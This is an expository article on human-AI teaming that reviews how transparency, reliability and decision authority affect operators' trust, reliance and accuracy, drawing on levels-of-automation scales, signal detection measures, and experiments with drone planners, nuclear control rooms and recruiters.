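# Transparency, reliability and decision authority as design settings for AI teammates

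## The settings of an AI teammate and how their effects are measured

Human-AI teaming is the study of people and AI systems that work on a shared task. It grew out of research on automation in fields such as aviation, process control and the armed forces, where engineers had to decide how much of a job to give to a machine and how much of the machine's activity the operator needed to see. The same questions now come up with software that ranks job applicants, writes code or plans a drone's route. Somebody has to choose how much of its reasoning the system shows, how many and what kinds of mistakes it may make, and what it may do without asking. Researchers treat these choices as settings. They vary one, hold the others constant as far as they can, and measure the effects on the people and the work.

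The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Processes and Effectiveness* (2022), a chapter in a US report written largely with military teams in mind, describes a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and pursue a common goal. An AI system can belong to such a group if it takes on a role and if its work and the work of the others depend on each other. An earlier chapter, *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, adds that the system needs some autonomy. By these criteria, a search-and-rescue dog qualifies as a teammate, but a gun, a helmet or a map does not, however heavily a soldier relies on it. The committee that wrote the report thinks a working animal may be a better comparison for AI than a human colleague.

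For the National Academies committee, calling an AI system a "teammate" does not imply that it is human-like or equal to the people on the team. Nor does the term imply that people give up control, since who commands whom depends on the mission or task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would still drop the word. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves the person's goals and create fewer false expectations. The committee grants that his objection has merit and that AI systems of the time fell well short of being good teammates. It keeps the word because "teammate" directs designers' attention to coordination, and the need for coordination grows as systems become more capable.

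Researchers apply the label "AI teammate" loosely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as who leads, who talks to whom and how long the team lasts, and found five kinds of team under a single definition. In one of the studies they discuss, a person and a face-recognition system decide who may enter a building. In another, two people and an AI system fly a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over easily from one kind of team to another, and they find it hard to distinguish a tool from a teammate. It is safest to define an AI teammate broadly, as an AI system that shares a task with one or more people and acts or advises with some independence.

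### What a designer can change

*Transparency* is how much a system shows of what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. A designer changes it by adding or removing parts of the display, such as a list of reasons, a confidence figure or a forecast. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand the system's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. By that definition, a program whose screen shows only an answer is opaque to the person using it, even if its code is published.

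*Reliability* is how often, and how consistently, a system is right on a given kind of task. A product's maker can raise it by training a better model or by keeping the system away from tasks it does badly. An experimenter can script the errors in advance, such as one in every four recommendations. The type of error matters as well as the rate, so two alarms with the same overall error rate can be very different to work with. An alarm that goes off on slight evidence will miss few real problems but raise many false alarms, while a higher threshold will reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. Drawing on earlier research, Chen and colleagues name a high false alarm rate as the most likely reason people lose trust in automation and stop using it.

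*Decision authority* is the right to make a decision or carry out an action without someone else's approval. The designer sets it by editing a list of the actions that need approval. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, give the example of a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. It might move a routine appointment without asking, but should get approval before cancelling an important meeting. An assistant that asks about everything is of little use, while one that asks about too little will eventually do something its user did not want. Authority can also vary from one action to another. The National Academies committee distinguishes between autonomy from whom and autonomy to do what, and mentions space hardware that enters a "safe mode" when it detects certain faults. The hardware has high autonomy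 for that one action, whatever the rules for its other actions.

A right to refuse is of little use to a person who cannot exercise it. The same chapter cites a NATO working group that listed what a person needs for meaningful control over an AI system: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's actions, enough time to step in, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. The last two depend heavily on the display. An approval step that works well with one screen may therefore become a formality with another, and an experiment that varies only authority provides little evidence about other displays.

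### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Designers cannot set *trust* directly because it is a person's attitude. The engineers John Lee and Katrina See defined it in 2004 as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. *Trustworthiness* is the set of qualities in the system that would justify trusting it, such as competence and good faith, though researchers divide these up in several ways. *Reliance* is how a person acts on the system's output, by accepting, checking or ignoring it.

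People's trust in a program can easily differ from how they use it. A nurse who distrusts a dosing program may still follow it at the end of a long shift because checking takes ten minutes. An auditor who trusts a program completely may recheck every figure because the rules require it. A questionnaire would measure their trust but not their behaviour.

Designers want *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with how well the system performs in the case at hand. People who trust a system too much accept output that is wrong, which is called over-reliance or misuse, while people who trust it too little reject output that is right, which is called under-reliance or disuse. Chen and colleagues therefore do not expect transparency to increase trust, since a clearer view of a poor system should make people trust it less. A study that reports only that users trusted a new display more has not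 shown that the display was good.

Automation bias, a well-known form of over-reliance, is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It produces errors of commission, in which the operator follows the machine despite signs that it is wrong, and errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. Some researchers call the behaviour behind the first "compliance" (acting on a cue) and the behaviour behind the second "reliance" (doing nothing when no cue comes), although both are reliance in the broad sense. An experiment that counts only accepted and rejected advice does not record errors of omission.

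### Ten levels of automation and four stages

The best-known scale of decision authority comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were reviewing how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms on the sea floor, and they ordered the possible divisions of labour between operator and computer into ten levels. In the form in which most later work uses the scale, they run as follows:

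1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so.
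10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The large step is between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is distracted, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead with the action at level 6. The upper levels mix authority with something closer to transparency, because from level 7 onwards the computer already has the authority to act, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards.

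A single number is also too coarse to describe most real systems. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers rate automation separately for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A drone planner might collect sensor data on its own, rank the threats it finds, suggest one route, and fly only after a person has agreed. It would rate high on the scale at the first stage and near the middle at the last two. Mirsky and colleagues still cite the ten-level scale as the canonical example of its type and note that authority can vary across the same four stages. However, researchers dispute whether levels of automation are a useful guide to design.

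### Three levels of transparency

Researchers studying transparency usually cite the model that Chen and colleagues built on the psychologist Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Chen and colleagues asked what an interface would have to show about the machine itself for an operator to have each of these three kinds of knowledge.

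Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind that action, including the constraints the system took into account. Level 3 adds projections of the consequences and the chance of success, along with the uncertainty in those projections. For example, a robot that carries supplies might show on its screen at level 1 that it is heading for the depot by the east road. At level 2 the screen also gives the reason, such as a bridge on the west road that cannot bear the load. At level 3 it adds an estimated arrival time with a margin of error, and an estimate of the risk of getting stuck.

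The transparency levels need not build on one another as the levels of awareness do in Endsley's theory. An operator who is short of time may do well enough with the proposed action and its likely outcome (levels 1 and 3), without the reasoning. Designers can therefore leave some information out, which is useful because every addition to the screen gives the operator more to read. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, but suggest that level 3 can offset some of the increase by giving operators the results of calculations they would otherwise do themselves, an effect that needs to be tested by experiment.

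### Measuring what the operator does with the advice

Suppose an AI teammate makes 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong. The operator, who cannot know in advance which are right, accepts 68 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 68 (hit) | 7 (miss) | 75 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 10 (false alarm) | 15 (correct rejection) | 25 |

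The labels come from signal detection theory. Chen and colleagues apply them to automation, where a "false alarm" means that the operator accepted wrong advice, not that an alarm went off for no reason.

The operator made the correct call 68 + 15 = 83 times out of 100, so accuracy is 83 percent, compared with 75 percent for the machine alone. The hit rate, the share of right advice accepted, is 68/75, or about 91 percent. The correct rejection rate, the share of wrong advice rejected, is 15/25, or 60 percent.

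An operator who accepts every recommendation without reading it would have an accuracy of 75 percent, only eight points lower than the first operator's, with a hit rate of 100 percent and a correct rejection rate of zero. This operator either cannot tell good advice from bad or does not try, so the accuracy score reflects only the machine's performance. If the machine improved to 95 percent, the operator would also score 95. A third operator who rejected all 25 wrong recommendations and 17 of the right ones would score 83 percent, the same as the first operator, despite working very differently.

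A person's accuracy in judging an AI teammate's advice depends on both how well they distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and how readily they accept advice in general, so accuracy alone cannot separate the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes this separation as the theory's main contribution to psychology. In one of its examples, instructions about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished the guilty from the innocent. A warning label on an AI system could similarly make people more suspicious of all its advice, good and bad.

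The theory supposes that each recommendation gives the operator some inner impression of soundness, stronger on average for right advice than for wrong, and that the operator accepts whatever passes a personal threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impression for right advice and the average for wrong advice, in standard deviations. To compute it, one converts the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F into positions on the standard bell curve, written z, and subtracts:

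d′ = z(H) − z(F) = z(0.907) − z(0.40) = 1.32 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.6

A d′ of zero means no discrimination, and it occurs whenever the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are equal. For an operator who accepts everything, both rates are 100 percent. Strictly, the formula fails in this case because z is infinite, but the equal rates still mean that the operator shows no discrimination.

*Bias*, written c, measures how far the threshold lies from the neutral point that favours neither answer:

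c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (1.32 − 0.25) ≈ −0.53

A negative value means a lean towards yes, so this operator tends to agree with the machine. When three recommendations in four are right, leaning towards acceptance improves accuracy. With the same sensitivity and no lean, the operator would score only about 78 percent, compared with the 83 percent achieved. The best possible threshold, at c of about −0.70, would barely improve on that 83 percent. If a wrong acceptance does far more damage than a wrong rejection, as it would with a drug dose or a weapon, the operator should be harder to persuade, even if accuracy falls somewhat.

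These measures have limits. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d′ is free of bias only if the impressions for right and for wrong advice both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and simple yes-or-no data cannot confirm that they do. Samples can also be small. With 25 wrong recommendations, one more correct rejection raises the correct rejection rate by four percentage points, and a more reliable machine gives researchers fewer errors to measure. The four-cell table also doesn't record what the operator does after rejecting advice. Chen and colleagues list a fifth outcome, in which the operator rightly overrides bad advice but replaces it with another wrong answer.

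### The settings as numbers

In *Towards Meaningfully Integrating Human-Autonomy Teaming in Applied Settings*, Schelble, Flathmann and McNeese (2020) drew on earlier studies to combine the settings into a model with five pillars. Transparency, reliability and level of autonomy are properties of the machine. The other two pillars are training and individual differences between people, such as culture and past experience with automation. The pillars affect one another. For instance, training works partly as a form of transparency, because someone who has practised with a system knows how it behaves without a display to explain it. Schelble and colleagues also want transparency to run in both directions, with sensors that measure how stressed or busy the person is so that the machine can take over side tasks when the person's load is high. The model identifies factors to consider but doesn't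 include any quantities.

In 2022 the National Academies committee judged that nobody had yet turned such descriptions into computational models or put figures on the relative importance of the parts. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, does both. Five simulated people and five simulated robots work through a stream of tasks for about 33 simulated hours. Reliability, transparency and autonomy are each a percentage, and each simulated person carries a trust score from 0 to 100 that moves up after a robot's successes and down after its failures. Kalluri ran five scenarios 50 times each. Four of them show the pattern:

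| | Baseline | Trust Recovery | Unreliable Robot | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 70% | 90% | 40% | 82% |
| Transparency | 50% | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Autonomy | 70% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Trust at the start | 50 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Trust at the end | 58.6 | 38.2 | 73.2 | 62.6 |
| Tasks completed successfully | 50.8% | 63.8% | 33.4% | 57.0% |
| Composite index | 0.662 | 0.700 | 0.591 | 0.714 |

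The Optimal scenario in the last column scores highest only on a composite index, and by a small margin, so its settings are not a recipe. The Trust Recovery scenario does better on successful tasks and on productivity, and different weights in the index would produce a different optimum. The Optimal teams also started with experienced operators, and operator experience is not a setting of the machine.

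Trust ended highest in Kalluri's team with the worst robots and lowest in the team with the best, which Kalluri takes as a sign of dangerous over-trust. The starting values account for much of this. Trust began at 70 in the unreliable team and rose by 3 points, while it began at 20 in the team with the best robots and rose by 18. Kalluri also suggests that transparency let the team with the best robots perform well despite low trust, because people could verify what the robots did. But when Kalluri varied the settings one at a time, reliability explained 93 percent of the variation in task success and transparency no more than 3 percent, so the better robots are enough to explain that team's performance.

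More basically, a simulated optimum is not evidence about people because the simulated operators respond to transparency according to the program's rules. None of them reads a screen, gets tired of reading it, or misunderstands it. A real display can include or omit a forecast, but no real display corresponds to "75 percent transparent". The optimum can be only as good as the rules that produce it. Kalluri checked those rules against a large pooled analysis of earlier experiments on trust in robots. The simulation ranked the influences on trust in about the right order, but the strength of the effect fell within the expected range for only four of the eight. Over a whole run, the simulated people also lost about a third as much trust as they gained, whereas the benchmark from the pooled analysis was losses one and a half times the gains. The simulation can suggest which combinations are worth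 testing, and Kalluri lists trials with real human-robot teams as future work.

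## Drone mission planners: showing operators more of the system's reasoning

Much of the experimental evidence on transparency comes from tasks in which a program recommends an uncrewed vehicle for a mission, or a plan for the vehicle, and the operator either accepts the recommendation or picks the alternative. Experimenters script the program's mistakes, vary how much of its reasoning appears on the screen, and count how often people accept right advice (the hit rate) and reject wrong advice (the correct rejection rate). When there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always means choosing the right one, so these two rates cover all of the operator's decisions.

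An early example is the base-defence game in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Each participant commanded a mixed fleet of land, air and sea vehicles, and a planning agent proposed how to use them. The agent's preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block, so a person who always agreed with it would have scored 62.5 percent. The display had three versions, one for each of Chen and colleagues' levels of transparency, and the fullest included uncertainties such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

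*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of the field, reports that people accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones when they had fuller displays. Neither a questionnaire nor eye-tracking measures showed a rise in workload. The displays presented projections and uncertainty together, so their separate effects remain unknown.

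### What the operator sees

Researchers at the University of Western Australia, in consultation with Australian defence scientists, have since run a series of experiments on a simpler task. Each mission shows a map with a search area and two vehicles, which may fly, drive or sail. Each vehicle has three scores, where lower is better: the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it will use. The mission also sets weights for the scores. Weights of 80, 10 and 10 percent make the choice easy because only one score matters much, while weights of 45, 45 and 10 percent make it hard.

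Four symbols on the map stand for conditions such as rain or a thunderstorm. A symbol raises or lowers one of a vehicle's scores only if it lies on that vehicle's route. Given enough time, an operator can work out the better vehicle from the map alone. The program, called the Recommender, does the same calculations and presents the vehicle it recommends as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

The experiments use up to three displays, each of which includes what the one before it shows:

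| Display | What it adds to the map and the recommendation | Levels in Chen and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The three weights, with larger rows for heavier weights | 1 |
| Medium | Which vehicle the program rates better on each score, and bars with its final figures | 1 and 2 |
| High | The conditions the program took into account, and the number it added or subtracted for each | 1, 2 and 3 |

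Suppose a drone needs 20 minutes to reach the search area and a thunderstorm on its route adds 14. The program wrongly adds 10 and estimates 30 minutes. The medium display shows a bar marked 30, so the operator has to redo the sum to find that it should be 34. The high display also shows a storm symbol and the number 10 above the bar, so the operator only has to compare the 10 with the 14 on the map. If the program has missed the storm, no symbol appears above the bar.

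The researchers included some missions with a mistake too small to change the answer, so that participants would have to judge whether an error mattered instead of picking Plan B whenever they spotted one.

### More right advice accepted, and just as much wrong advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave this task to 131 students. Each completed 100 missions with the low display and 100 with the high one, with up to 25 seconds per mission and feedback after each. The program was right 75 percent of the time, and the training described it as "only reasonably reliable". About half of the students also saw a label with the program's confidence. The results for the 64 who did not were as follows:

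| | Low display | High display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (right advice accepted) | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate (wrong advice rejected) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias, c (negative = leans towards agreeing) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Over 100 missions, the high-transparency display led the average student to accept about four or five more of the 75 right recommendations. The student accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones with either display. Overall accuracy rose from roughly 82 percent to between 86 and 87 percent. The students also worked faster and found the work slightly easier, even though they had more to read. Their trust in the system rose too, although explanations have made systems seem less trustworthy in other settings.

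The program's help at the low level looks modest compared with what these students could do alone. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found that in 20 practice missions without the program, the students were 84 percent accurate and averaged 14 seconds per correct decision. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the students were still learning during practice, but advice with little explanation seems to have saved them time without making them more accurate, and the gain in accuracy seems to have come with the explanation.

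The students got better at telling good advice from bad, but they also became more inclined to agree, so they rejected no more of the bad advice. By a rough calculation from the average d′ and c, better discrimination alone would have raised the correct rejection rate by about six percentage points, while the stronger inclination to agree lowered it by about five.

The lean made sense for accuracy, because the best value of c for these students was about −0.50 and the high display moved them closer to it. But where sending the wrong vehicle is the more serious error, a display that leaves the number of accepted errors unchanged does not reduce the main risk.

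The same pattern has turned up repeatedly. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of the group's experiments with this task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. The high-transparency display raised the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and increased trust. It did not raise the correct rejection rate, and it made people more inclined to agree with the system.

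Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between uncrewed vehicles in a similar way. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report that greater transparency in that experiment instead led to more automation bias, fewer correct rejections and poorer discrimination. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite the same experiment in their review, but state that no study they covered found a decline in decision accuracy. Shayne Loft is an author of both the 2021 and 2024 papers, so the 2024 account is probably more reliable.

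Researchers have not settled why more information helps less when the advice is wrong. They usually attribute it to automation bias, meaning that people don't examine the extra information closely enough to verify the advice. The display may also contribute, because a hazard that the program has missed appears as a blank space above a bar, which is easy to overlook. This second explanation is conjecture, but it could be tested by comparing missed hazards with miscalculated ones, ideally with eye-tracking.

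### Why a confidence label gave no net gain

The high display leaves out the chance that the recommendation is right, which Chen and colleagues place at level 3. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this separately by labelling every recommendation shown to the other 67 students either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". Students learned in training that these labels meant a 90 or 60 percent chance of being right, and the labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones.

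Students with the labels did no better than students without them. Their hit rates were 89 and 88 percent, their correct rejection rates 72 and 73 percent, and their d′ scores practically identical. Yet they had plainly used the labels:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias, c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
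| Time taken for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

The confidence labels changed how readily people accepted advice, but not how well they could tell right advice from wrong. People accepted more of both on missions labelled "highly confident". On missions labelled "somewhat confident", they were slower and more sceptical, and rejected more of both. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

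The confidence labels had much the same effect on accuracy with either display. The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the program's reasoning when an error was likely, and that the high display would then give them something useful to study, but they found no sign of this.

The labels also offered little room to improve accuracy. By the rates in the table, students chose correctly on about 88 percent of the highly confident missions, and accepting every recommendation would have raised that to 90 percent. On the somewhat confident missions, they chose correctly about 82 percent of the time, and accepting every recommendation would have lowered that to 60 percent. The best simple strategy was therefore to accept recommendations marked highly confident and check the rest. This would have raised overall accuracy by about one percentage point and saved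 some time, but students would have accepted every wrong recommendation marked highly confident.

Showing confidence worked better in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice building up on an aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But when the system reported low confidence, it was right just 25 percent of the time, so pilots could do well by always disagreeing with it in those cases, and some reported doing so. In the drone task, low-confidence advice was still right more often than not, so the same habit would have hurt performance.

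Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point to a second difference. Alarms with graded warnings ("potentially too high" as well as "too high") have improved performance in experiments where people also had another task. A hint about where to look is more useful to someone with little time to check. However, Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from a graded aid in a simple colour-judgement task, whether the aid gave a rating, odds or a percentage. A confidence label is perhaps most useful when a low value means the advice is probably wrong, or when the operator cannot check everything.

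### Information without a recommendation

If people rely on the recommendation, one remedy would be to remove it and keep the information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tried this with 142 students. One group had only the map and the weights, and the others also had the medium or the high display. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5 percent of the time, and 60 without. After each choice, the students with the extra information also had to judge whether the program's figures were accurate.

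Recommendations raised the accuracy of students' choices from 85 percent to 89 percent. Students who had both a recommendation and the extra information were 91 percent accurate, better than the program alone or students without its advice. Without a recommendation, the extra information did not help. Accuracy was 86 percent, about the same as with the map alone.

The results gave some support to the idea that a recommendation discourages checking. Students judged the program's figures correctly on 94 percent of missions without a recommendation and 93 percent with one. The difference was statistically significant but very small, and the higher accuracy did not lead to better choices. The claim that information helps only alongside a recommendation is also somewhat uncertain. Gegoff and colleagues (2025) had planned the separate comparisons that support it, but when they tested directly whether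 the benefit differed between missions with and without a recommendation, they found no significant difference.

The experiment also qualifies the finding that transparency makes people faster. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the medium display and 15.7 seconds with the high one. Students made correct decisions faster when they saw the program's sums than when they saw only its totals, but neither display made them faster than having no extra information. Part of the delay probably arose because students who saw the figures also had to make a judgement about them.

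### Changing transparency and reliability together

A display that suits a mediocre program may not suit a very good one. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) studied 193 participants in four groups, which combined a program reliability of 65 or 90 percent with medium or high display transparency. Participants did not know the exact reliability, but their training told them whether to expect errors relatively often or only occasionally. To score a hit, a participant had to accept the right plan and also say correctly whether the program's information was accurate.

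With the medium display, people who worked with the 65 percent program had much lower hit rates than those who worked with the 90 percent program. Evidently, they had either grown wary and were rejecting good advice, or could not tell whether the figures behind it were sound. This gap largely disappeared with the high display, which let people see the calculations and judge each recommendation on its merits instead of by the program's record. People were also faster with the high display, taking 13.5 seconds per correct decision instead of 18.0.

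The high display did not help with the opposite problem. Among people who had it, the correct rejection rate was 76 percent with the less reliable program and 65 percent with the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people who rarely see errors stop looking closely, however much the screen shows them. The evidence for this drop is weaker than the evidence on hit rates, because the drop appeared in a planned comparison but the overall tests for correct rejections found no significant effect of either setting. Each person's rate is also based on very few cases, since the 90 percent program gave faulty information on only 12 of 120 missions, and not all of those led to wrong advice.

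Users of a more reliable planner can accept fewer errors overall even if they correctly reject a smaller share of them. Suppose that every faulty mission had produced wrong advice. Over 100 missions, users of the less reliable planner would miss 24 percent of 35 errors, or about eight, while users of the more reliable one would miss 35 percent of 10, or three to four. The remaining errors may still be serious, however, and users are less alert to them.

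Participants trusted the 90 percent reliable program more than the 65 percent reliable one. Their trust averaged 3.1 and 2.3 respectively on a five-point scale. The fuller display made no difference to trust in this experiment.

Hussein and colleagues varied the same two settings with a simulated swarm of drones. As Gegoff and colleagues describe it, the swarm was right 70 or 90 percent of the time, and participants worked with or without transparency information. Higher reliability led people to accept more correct advice, but also to accept more advice without checking it and to miss more errors. Transparency improved accuracy and trust about equally at both reliability levels, so it did not offset the effect of high reliability here either.

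In the swarm study, trust that came mainly from the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more and reject less of its advice overall, while trust that came from transparency was associated with more correct rejections and better performance (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022, *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*). This result is more favourable to transparency than that of the Australian task, where the gain came from accepting correct advice. The results might differ because the swarm study compared some information with none, or because it measured checking as a separate act.

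Both settings also matter in larger teams. Eloy and colleagues had 19 pairs of students work with an agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. The agent's reliability and its explanations both affected how much the students trusted it, and the explanations did not add to their mental effort. When the agent communicated less, the students also trusted each other less, an effect that experiments with a single operator cannot measure.

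### From students to nuclear operators

Nearly all of these participants were students who had learned the task that day. Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work in the wider literature, published up to the start of 2021. Twelve used people with no expertise in the job, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The studies reported their results too unevenly for the reviewers to combine the numbers, so they grouped the studies by the participants' task.

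In six studies, people responded to proposals, as in the drone task. Transparency mostly helped them accept right advice and reject wrong advice, without adding to their workload. Its effect on speed was mixed. In five studies, people supervised a system and stepped in when necessary. Their situation awareness and performance tended to improve with transparency, though less consistently. In the remaining six, people only watched, for example by following a video feed of a robotic squad member or riding in a self-driving car. The benefit for them was unclear. Only one of these six studies measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them. Researchers also have little performance to measure when people only watch, so the unclear benefit partly reflects a lack of evidence.

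*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 paper on how transparency affects compliance with automation, summarises a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that did combine results across studies. Greater transparency had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed, and it also increased people's dependence on the automation. So the tendency to agree with the automation is not limited to one Australian laboratory's studies.

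This is not limited to beginners. In one study in the review, airline pilots had to land aircraft at alternative sites, using a planner that recommended diversions. Part of their job was to check whether the recommendations were valid, and they did less checking when the planner was more transparent. A count of checks cannot show whether this was efficient, because the display had already answered their questions, or over-reliance, because it had merely reassured them.

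The most realistic evidence comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Licensed control-room operators had to run or supervise the plant and respond when something went wrong. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe all three experiments.

In the first two experiments, the automation worked on individual components, such as a controller for one part of the process. The transparent version showed the automation's activity beside the relevant component and had further displays for detailed monitoring. The second experiment added spoken messages. The operators reported lower workload, responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations in the process and completed more of their goals. Their situation awareness improved only in the second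 experiment, when the messages covered both what equipment had failed and why.

In the third experiment, a single agent ran the whole plant through a cold start-up while operators watched and intervened if it stopped. Two extra displays showed the agent's current step, its past and present activities, and any alerts. This time the displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal completion. Operators with the extra displays noticed fewer process deviations and checked system information less often than operators without them.

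Several things changed between the experiments, so it is hard to tell which was to blame. The agent was more independent, the operators had moved from running the plant to overseeing it, and the transparency information was on separate screens instead of beside the equipment. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators lacked the capacity to monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the new screens drew their attention away from the process. Whatever the cause, operators have to divide their attention between a display that explains the agent and the displays that show what it is acting on. The students in the drone task didn't have this problem because nothing else needed their attention.

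Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite other, more encouraging studies with experts, on ship navigation and the supervision of automated driving, which generally found better performance with transparency. They also warn that adding transparency to a whole work system can change people's roles and how they divide the work, with effects that a test of one display will not predict.

### Letting operators choose

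If a fuller display is sometimes useful and sometimes a burden, operators might do better by opening it only when they need it. People who ask for information may also read it more carefully. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two experiments on the drone task, with a program that was right 80 percent of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with the low display, 50 with the high one and 50 with a choice between them.

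The 73 students in the first experiment looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then picked a display. They chose the high-transparency display on 39 percent of missions. Twelve students never chose it and four always did. Students had rated the missions on which they chose it as harder, at an average of 5.5 out of 10 against 3.9 for the others. Raising the stakes had no detectable effect. Students chose the high-transparency display on 40 percent of the missions where a wrong choice would lose them more bonus money, against 37 percent of the rest.

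Letting students choose the display did not improve their accuracy. They accepted 91 percent of right advice when they could choose, 92 percent with the high display and 88 percent with the low one. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not differ across the three conditions. They also rated the workload higher when they had to choose.

This was a poor test because discrimination was no better with the high display than with the low one. The six-second preview may have already given students much of the information in the high display. The missions with low and high displays also came in random order, which may have kept students from settling into a way of using either. The researchers therefore dropped the preview, put each display in its own block, and ran a second experiment with 88 new students. In the block with a choice, the low display appeared first and students could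 open the rest with one click.

The students opened it on 43 percent of missions, and 21 of them never did. Again, being able to choose did not improve accuracy over a fixed display, although the students trusted the program somewhat more when they could choose than when they had only the low display. The difference between the fixed high and low displays was closer to that in the group's earlier work, but it was still not statistically significant in the overall test. The comparison is therefore firmer than in the first experiment, though not conclusive.

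Practice may be part of the explanation. In the second experiment, students performed the same with all three displays in their first block. By the last block, students with the high display discriminated better and decided faster than students with the low one, while students with a choice did not differ reliably from either group. Learning to read the fuller display seems to take about 100 missions, and people who open it on fewer than half of their missions get less practice.

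## Recruiters with a more accurate assistant: raising reliability

Designers can also make the system more accurate without changing the display. But people change how they work when the assistant changes, so a better assistant may not improve the team. In the drone experiments, people with a more reliable program may have rejected a smaller share of its wrong advice. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether this effect could be strong enough to make people perform worse with a more accurate assistant.

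In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter sees a machine's signal about a candidate and either follows it or makes an effort that reveals the right answer. The effort is worthwhile only if the signal leaves enough doubt. The recruiter always checks a useless machine and never checks a perfect one, and is always right in both cases. In between, the recruiter sometimes follows a wrong signal, so the recruiter's accuracy first falls and then rises as the machine improves. A better machine never leaves the recruiter worse off, because the saved effort makes up for the extra mistakes, but it can hurt the employer, who cares only about the decisions.

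### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience. They charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so every decision had a right answer.

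One group worked without AI. The other three received recommendations that were right about 75 percent, 85 percent or nearly 100 percent of the time. The 75 and 85 percent assistants came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict the same maths scores. The 85 percent assistant was the best of these programs, and the 75 percent assistant combined two middling ones.

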